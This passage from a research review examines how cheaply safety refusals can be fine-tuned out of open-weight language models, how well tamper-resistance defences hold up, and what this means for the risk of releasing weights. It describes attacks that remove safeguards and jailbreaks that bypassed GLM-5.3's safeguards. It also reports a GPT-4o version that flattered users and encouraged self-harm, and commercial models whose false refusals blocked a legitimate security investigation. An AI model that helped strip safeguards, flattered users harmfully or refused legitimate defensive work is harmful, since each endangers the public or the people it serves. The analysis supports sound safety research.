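The utility limit kept some misleading results out of the comparison. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, so its answers might have been of little use. The harmfulness grade also depends on how well a model writes. The Llama 3 chat models refused about as often as the base models but ended up more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers.

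The five published defences, all applied to Llama 3 8B Instruct, achieved little. CRL had a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack its MMLU-Pro score was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 of the 27 points lost came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit was measured from TAR's reduced score, so it did not count this loss.

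Hossain and colleagues also trained their own defended models by applying seven methods to each of three base or chat models. Four of the methods changed average harmfulness after deliberate attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two methods cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet the models' average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

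In preliminary tests on larger models without a special defence, 64 harmful examples were enough to bring Qwen3 32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93. The tests gave no sign that larger models need more examples. They do not show whether larger models need fewer, because the team did not look for the smallest set that would work.

The defences helped against a weakened attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used training data that was only 2% harmful. Two defences were tuned separately for each of three models. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 and that of the Llama 3 8B base model from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR reduced the chat model's harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model still reached at least 0.82.

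So these defences can lengthen the first, flat part of the curve, but only where someone else limits the training. A company that offers hosted fine-tuning can cap the number of steps, screen the data and repair the model afterwards, so it might get some use from a tuned defence if a few harmful examples slip past its filters. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no such limits. The tuned defences also reduced capability, with Booster still lowering the Llama chat model's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points.

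### Why outside testers find less resistance

Designers report that their safeguards withstand training on thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues put the limit at several hundred steps in outside tests. In the November talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put it lower, at a few dozen to perhaps a couple of hundred steps.

Part of this gap may arise because some tests count examples and others count training steps. RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful material towards random noise, withstood up to 10,000 harmful examples in its designers' tests. If each step uses 64 examples, one pass through 10,000 takes about 156 steps. But the difference in units cannot explain the result for TAR, whose designers reported that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

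Chance explains some of the rest. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the TAR designers' own attacks five times each, with only random differences between runs. The designers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised biology accuracy to about 45%. In the retest, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The designers had not misreported anything, since their figures were within the range of the repeated runs. But an attacker can run the training several times and keep the best result, so an average is a poor guide to how hard the safeguards are to remove. RepNoise's results also varied between runs, and in some settings its worst runs were about as harmful as those of the undefended model.

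Tests also favour a defence if its designers used the same attacks to improve it. When Tamirisa and colleagues found attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR, they added them to their tests. This is good practice, but it means they had already improved the final version against many of the attacks used to test it. They acknowledged that its resistance to some other kinds of fine-tuning varied.

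Designers of defences may also stop their test attacks too early. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and continued the same attack for 3,375 steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. The average increase was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest was 0.02. With the most aggressive training, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first pass through the data, as it did without a defence, so the delay was often short too.

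Qi, Wei and colleagues compare a sound claim that a model resists removal of its safety behaviour to a safe's security rating. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defended model's rating could similarly state the kinds of training tested and the number of steps, but buyers would have to remember that attackers can use other methods and train for as long as they like.

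### What the steps cost

The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood would cost about 200 dollars. This is in line with Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars for thousands of steps. At 2 cents a step, a trial of 300 steps would cost 6 dollars, and a search with 40 such trials would cost 240 dollars.

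Larger models cost more per step, but computing gets cheaper over time. The essay asks how resistant a safeguard would have to be to keep the price of breaking it above 10,000 dollars for three years. It assumes that the price $C$ depends on the number of weights $N$ as

$$C=C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

where $C_0$ is 200 dollars and $N_0$ is 7 billion. If $k$ is 1, the price rises in proportion to the model's size. The table works out the $k$ needed under the essay's two rates of falling cost, one for better hardware alone and one that also includes better algorithms.

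| | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price needed today | 27,000 dollars | 740,000 dollars |
| Multiple of 200 dollars | 137 | 3,700 |
| $k$ needed with 70 billion weights | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| $k$ needed with 700 billion weights | 1.1 | 1.8 |

According to the essay, nobody has published a measurement of $k$. If the number of steps stayed the same as models grew, $k$ would be about 1, which is nearly enough for the largest model in the slower case. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would push $k$ below 1.

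The faster rate probably overstates the problem. It describes how fast the cost of training a new model to a given standard is falling, and better training methods do not necessarily make it cheaper to fine-tune a model that is already public. They do lower the maximum cost that any safeguard can impose on someone trying to remove it, since nobody would pay more to do that than to train an equivalent model. At the faster rate, that maximum falls a hundredfold in a little over three years.

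These sums cover only computing. Skill and suitable data could be greater obstacles, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data would hinder an attacker. That need can hardly matter much for removing refusals, because a few dozen examples are often enough.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of this research argue that the field is young. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes methods such as TAR as promising but early-stage and technically demanding. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, for longer, or during pretraining, though they accept that training after pretraining may have fundamental limits.

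The only defence found to have partly survived outside testing is VAA, a 2025 method. In Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, it kept the harmfulness of Zephyr 7B at or below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model started with an average score of 42.5% on four general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one, and VAA worked less well on the other three models. On Qwen3 8B, harmfulness reached 0.36 and ended at 0.24, while the general score fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. That could count as a success for the defence, because the attacker was left with a poor model, unless an earlier checkpoint from the same run was more useful.

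Newer methods have not clearly done better. CTRAP, published in 2026, is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training. Zephyr with this defence still rose from 0.03 to 0.52 in harmfulness and lost only about an eighth of its general score. *Fool's Gold* reports that outside attacks also broke SEAM, another 2026 method with the same aim. Rosati and colleagues found that even models trained on filtered pretraining data lost much of their advantage in one test, after the weights were prepared in a way that took few resources. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still described current safeguards as typically failing across the range of possible changes to a model.

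Defences might work better together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends combining methods before, during and after training. *Fool's Gold* proposes deceiving attackers about what they have extracted, and suggests combining this with methods that protect refusals. The combination could help even after an attacker removes the refusals, because they would still have to check whether the model's answers were true. Outsiders need to test the combination itself, since defences that fail to the same attack add little to each other.

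Delaying removal is useful if it gives society time to prepare for what a model could do. A delay of several hundred training steps lasts only minutes, which is too short on its own. A safeguard would have to make removal too expensive or difficult for most attackers for several years, and current safeguards are far from doing that.

The case for these defences is stronger when safeguards are removed by accident. A developer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work is not trying to defeat its safeguards and will not repeat the training until they fail. In TamperBench, CRL lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 with no loss on MMLU-Pro, but did not change the average after deliberate attacks.

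## Whether cheap removal favours attackers of open models

Being able to remove safety behaviour with little data helps attackers who have downloaded a model, because nobody else can restore that behaviour in their copy. Whether publishing the weights makes serious attacks more likely also depends on other factors, mainly what the model can do, what attackers could use instead and how well defenders can respond. In 2025, OpenAI concluded that its open-weight model added little to the existing risk. Open models have since come much closer to the best closed ones at hacking, so OpenAI's conclusion is a poor guide to newer releases.

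### The argument in four premises

The case against publishing weights often starts from how little it takes to remove refusals. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Removing safety behaviour costs little compared with what attackers can spend.
2. Defenders cannot restore safety behaviour in copies that attackers hold.
3. A model stripped of its safety behaviour gives attackers harmful abilities that matter.
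4. Nothing else cancels the effect, such as other models attackers could use anyway or defences outside the model.

If all four premises are true, publishing the weights shifts the balance towards attackers. The fine-tuning experiments mostly support the premise that removing safety behaviour takes little data. Someone could accept that fine-tuning on ten examples removes a model's refusals and still reject the conclusion, for instance because the model contains no dangerous information.

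### What a higher removal cost would deter

A higher removal cost deters an attacker only if it exceeds what the attacker can pay. The table shows which of three hypothetical attackers could afford removal at different prices: a lone fraudster with 500 dollars, a criminal group with 50,000 and a state agency with 10 million.

| Cost of removal | Fraudster | Criminal group | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|
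| 0.20 dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 200 dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 dollars | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 million dollars | No | No | Yes |

Qi and colleagues paid less than 20 cents for their ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A hundredfold rise from there would deter none of the three. Lermen and colleagues spent under 200 dollars on Llama 2-Chat 70B, and a hundredfold rise from 200 dollars would deter the fraudster. In general, if $F(c)$ is the share of attackers whose budget is below $c$, a hundredfold rise deters

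$$F(100c)-F(c)$$

of them. With 1,000 fraudsters, 20 criminal groups and 2 state agencies, a rise from 200 to 20,000 dollars deters 1,000 of the 1,022 attackers. That is 98% of them, but the 22 who remain are probably the most capable.

Even this assumes that each attacker pays separately for removal. If one criminal group spends 20,000 dollars on removal and sells copies of the stripped model for 50 dollars, all 1,000 fraudsters can afford one, and the group makes a profit. A higher removal cost therefore protects against poor attackers only if it also stops every richer attacker who would share or sell the stripped model.

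Sharing also weakens the usual objection that an attacker needs skill and time as well as computing, since only the first person needs the skill. Running the model can still be expensive. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai has 320 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary laptop.

However, high running costs make the removal cost matter less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a computer network cost 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model. Fifty attempts would cost 2,300 dollars, so a 200-dollar removal would add less than 9%. Raising the removal cost tenfold would increase the total from 2,500 to 4,300 dollars, which would stop few attackers who were already prepared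 to spend 2,500.

The premise about cost therefore holds for current models. Tamper-resistant training has not produced a lasting rise large enough to change this.

### Who acts last

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can act last, because it can repair a damaged model and refuse to serve it if the repair fails. When attackers can download the weights, they act last, because they have no reason to install a repaired version that the developer publishes later.

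Let $c$ be the cost of removal, $B$ the attacker's budget, $s$ the cost of restoration and $P$ the most a provider will spend on repairing one model. If the provider notices the damage, the attacker ends up with a harmful model when

$$c\le B \;\text{ and }\; s>P \quad\text{(hosted)},\qquad\qquad c\le B \quad\text{(downloaded)}$$

The number of examples needed for restoration, $s$, appears only in the hosted case. If removal takes 100 examples, someone with a downloaded copy is equally well off whether repair takes one example or a million. The ratio of removal examples to restoration examples therefore hardly matters to the debate over publishing weights, which depends on whether attackers have the resources to remove the safety behaviour.

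The cost of restoration matters a good deal to a provider. Suppose a company fine-tunes 10,000 models a month for customers and repairs each one. Zhang, He and colleagues reported that their one-example method takes 0.02 chip-hours per repair. At 4 dollars per chip-hour, the monthly bill would be 800 dollars. If each repair took a full day on one chip, the bill would be 960,000 dollars, and the provider would probably repair only the models that failed a test.

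Providers can also withdraw a hosted model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

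Defenders still have some options after a model is published. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies that host models know which ones they run, so developers might be able to work with them on monitoring. Websites can also delete copies whose safety behaviour has been removed. These measures make such copies harder to find and use, especially for casual users, but they don't affect copies on private computers, which people can keep sharing directly.

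A provider that acts last may still not catch the problem, because its tests may miss the damage or a user may trick the model without changing it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. Hosting still gives the provider a chance to intervene, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

### Whom cheap repair helps

Restoring refusals with little data still helps people who want their model to be safe. A hospital that has accidentally weakened a model's refusals may need only about ten examples to repair it. Someone who holds the weights and doesn't want to misuse them is in the same position as a hosted provider, because they make the final changes to their own copy.

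The same is true of companies that deploy models other people have altered. A firm might download a version adapted for customer service without knowing how the adaptation affected the model's refusals. Testing and repairing the model protects the firm's customers and makes its product harder to misuse. The firm should also check for false refusals. Accidental damage may well be more common than deliberate removal, though nobody seems to have counted either.

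### What the refusals were holding back

Removing refusals gives an attacker nothing if the model would have answered anyway. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found that the unmodified model never refused during their hacking tests, so training it to stop refusing brought no benefit there. On one of their biology tests, however, the unmodified model refused everything.

Other open-weight models also have weak safeguards against hacking requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. AISI reports that safeguards barely affected its tests of recent open models. If a developer publishes a capable hacking model that seldom refuses, the danger comes from publishing it, and making its refusals harder to remove would achieve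 little.

A stripped model can also be harmless because it lacks the necessary ability. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, every model failed to complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to information relevant to biological weapons compared with an internet search. They added that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack.

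This objection is now much weaker for hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.ai's model for Anthropic, a company that sells closed models. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

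In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in web browsers. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, succeeded in 56. Because the flaws were already known, the exploits would mainly threaten the many people who had not installed the latest updates.

The evidence therefore supports the premise about harmful abilities well for hacking, where open models tend to refuse few requests. The ability to remove refusals with little data matters more in biology, where at least some models do refuse, but the published evidence that a model without refusals would enable an attack is weaker.

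### Marginal risk

Critics of the argument most often attack its last premise. They say that attackers already have other models, search engines and ordinary software, so one more model changes little. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to assess this marginal risk. If $W$ is everything already available, $M$ the new model and $R$ the expected harm from misuse, then

$$\text{marginal risk}(M)=R(W\cup\{M\})-R(W)$$

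Their framework for estimating it has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and the likely attackers, establishes how much of this harm already occurs, identifies existing defences, looks for evidence that the open model adds to the harm, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They stress that the gaps leave the studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but don't make them wrong.

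They also applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in 2024, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models on their own systems. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Anyone could run an image model fine-tuned to make them, which took much less skill than photo editing, and there was no good way to stop it.

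The answer also depends on whether a developer compares publishing the weights with not releasing the model at all or with offering it only as a hosted service. The marginal risk is smaller in the second comparison if users can also misuse the hosted version. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover unforeseen threats.

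### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied similar reasoning before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It asked whether an attacker could train the model to a level of capability the company calls High, and whether the release would advance what open models could do. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

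| Tests | Compared with | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | o3 | One point better on one, worse on three |
| OpenAI's four biology tests | Three open-weight models | Generally the best, though often by little |
| Outside biology tests | o3 | About the same on average |
| Outside biology tests | DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About 3 to 5 points better |
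| Hacking tests | o3 | No better on any |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not substantially advance the frontier, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

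The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the team fine-tuned only their own model and the others might have improved with the same training. The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. The team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, which nobody outside OpenAI could download, to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent parts. If o3's safeguards kept attackers from getting that much, gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests.

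The team may also have underestimated how much gpt-oss could help an attacker. They trained it on a fairly small dataset and gave it only simple tools. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker who made that many attempts on a live system would probably be exposed, but one searching for flaws in a private copy of the software probably would not.

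Wallace and colleagues point out a further problem with relying on marginal risk. Suppose developers publish a series of models with dangerous abilities $C_1, C_2,\dots,C_n$, each compared only with the one before. The increases add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i-C_{i-1})=C_n-C_0$$

If each model scores 4 points higher than the last and every developer considers 4 points acceptable, five releases raise the score by 20 points, though no one approved a rise that large. The team therefore recommends also considering a model's absolute risk.

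### Why Thinking Machines published Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains why the company published Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models might make harmful abilities easier to use, since they are easy to adapt and work with images and sound as well as text.

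The company tested the models on dangerous subjects and on harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Among them, FAR.AI tested it on weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested it for attempts to deceive or sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

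In Thinking Machines' own tests, both models performed about as well as other open-weight models. This supports the claim that their marginal risk is low, but it is little help in judging whether the existing level of risk is acceptable. Thinking Machines partly addresses this by also asking whether "the ecosystem" is ready for a model, meaning whether organisations can fix flaws and detect attacks in time. It proposes releasing capable models in stages, for example through monitored access and hosted fine-tuning, and widening access only when the evidence supports it.

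Staged release suits the difference between hosted and downloaded models. In the early stages, while the provider hosts the model, it can learn how people misuse it and respond. Publishing the weights is the only stage the provider can't reverse, so if the evidence from the earlier stages turns out to be misleading, it can apply the lesson only to its next model.

### Whether these conclusions hold for newer models

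The judgements about gpt-oss and Inkling depended on those models' abilities and on what else was available at the time, both of which can change quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Baptista and Chen reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest closed models. It was weaker at turning those flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because of the model's hacking ability.

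This weakens the two main reasons for considering an open release low-risk. OpenAI could say in 2025 that gpt-oss was not very good at hacking, but nobody could say that of GLM-5.3. Attackers also could not easily use a closed model of similar ability instead, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to organisations it had vetted. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers. An attacker might still have turned to GLM-5.2 or to stolen access to a closed model, but these would have been either less capable or less dependable.

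Once GLM-5.3 is public, however, the next model with the same abilities has a low marginal risk, because attackers already have something just as good. Nobody can recall published weights, so one risky release permanently makes later ones look safer by this measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and others use marginal risk to judge single releases. The measure remains useful for that, but it is less suitable for deciding how capable open models should be allowed to become.

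The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with existing ones, and that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm the model will eventually do. Later fine-tuning may weaken its safeguards, for example. It therefore recommends setting out in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

### Stripped models in circulation

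People publish many models with their safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. An NPR story carried by WYSU (2026) gives a count of over 6,000 in May for one common removal method, compared with about 600 in 2024.

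These figures support the point about sharing. An attacker often doesn't need to remove a model's safety behaviour, because someone else has already done it and posted the result. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could do the work themselves but thinks offering stripped models to everyone is a different matter.

The counts are much weaker evidence of harm. They depend on labels chosen by the people who upload the models, and nobody has checked whether all 6,500 comply with harmful requests or still work well. Many may be versions of the same few originals, or small models with little dangerous ability. The totals also don't show how many people downloaded each model or what they used it for. The tenfold rise since 2024 may partly reflect the growth of the site as a whole.

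The counts could also be too low, since they leave out stripped models that are unlabelled or private. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) says that criminals increasingly build malicious services on stripped models, and that the difficulty of identifying these models among the many online had hindered research.

Using a stripped model does not by itself show bad intent. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool just makes a model answer. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems, but a model that answers everything may not have been designed for that purpose. In October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that was openly advertised for attacks, while other models with similar descriptions stayed up.

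### Attacks that use open models

There is some evidence that attackers are using open models, whether or not their safety behaviour has been removed. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attacks' greater speed and scale and lower cost largely to the wide availability of hacking software combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models.

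The agency's account supports both sides. Attackers evidently find open models useful. But they can also get AI help through the resellers, without downloading any weights. The agency also said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and gave typical attackers no new capability. It did not say what share of the attacks used open models, or how many of those models had lost their safety behaviour. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but this could be a coincidence.

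Even so, a model can increase harm without enabling anything new, because criminals can attempt more attacks if they become cheaper and faster. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 on tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model of similar ability, both solved every time, compared with $15.17 for Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 on tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, compared with $12.50 for Opus. Comparing only the models' highest scores would not show these differences in cost.

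The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that open models matter more to criminals than a restricted model because criminals can run open models privately and use them throughout an operation. On this view, an open model somewhat below the frontier could do more harm than the best model. The argument is plausible, but it is mostly about what criminals could do rather than what they have done.

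By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that none occurred, because victims may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine, and a month is a short time to investigate an attack.

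### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders benefit from open models too, and sometimes from the same lack of refusals. In July 2026, an attacker using AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the company asked leading commercial models to help analyse its records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

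Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, argues in The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong* that the case shows why open models make cyber defence easier. It does show that a false refusal can be harmful in an emergency. Defenders can also fine-tune an open model that refuses legitimate security work, so easy removal helps both sides. But closed providers could have solved this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

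Vetting helps only those the provider selects. That may not include a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software, but either can use a capable open-weight model without anyone's permission. AISI lists other advantages of open weights, including that organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines and that no provider can change or withdraw the model they rely on. Open weights also let outsiders study safety. Most of the experiments on removing and restoring refusals used Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Gemma models and would have been impossible without access to the weights.

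These gains probably outweigh the help to attackers in some subjects but not in others. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more from automated searches for software flaws, because they have better access to their own systems. They assumed that defenders would keep their lead in tools and invest in using them. Organisations with access to the best closed models now have a lead of only months, and those without such access may have none. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until users install the fix, and the British agency's account suggests that many organisations are slow to install fixes.

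Defenders can send out a software update within days, but they have no equivalent in biology. A vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute, even with a model's help. An open model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon would therefore be harder to defend against than one that finds software flaws, and the ease of removing its refusals would matter more.
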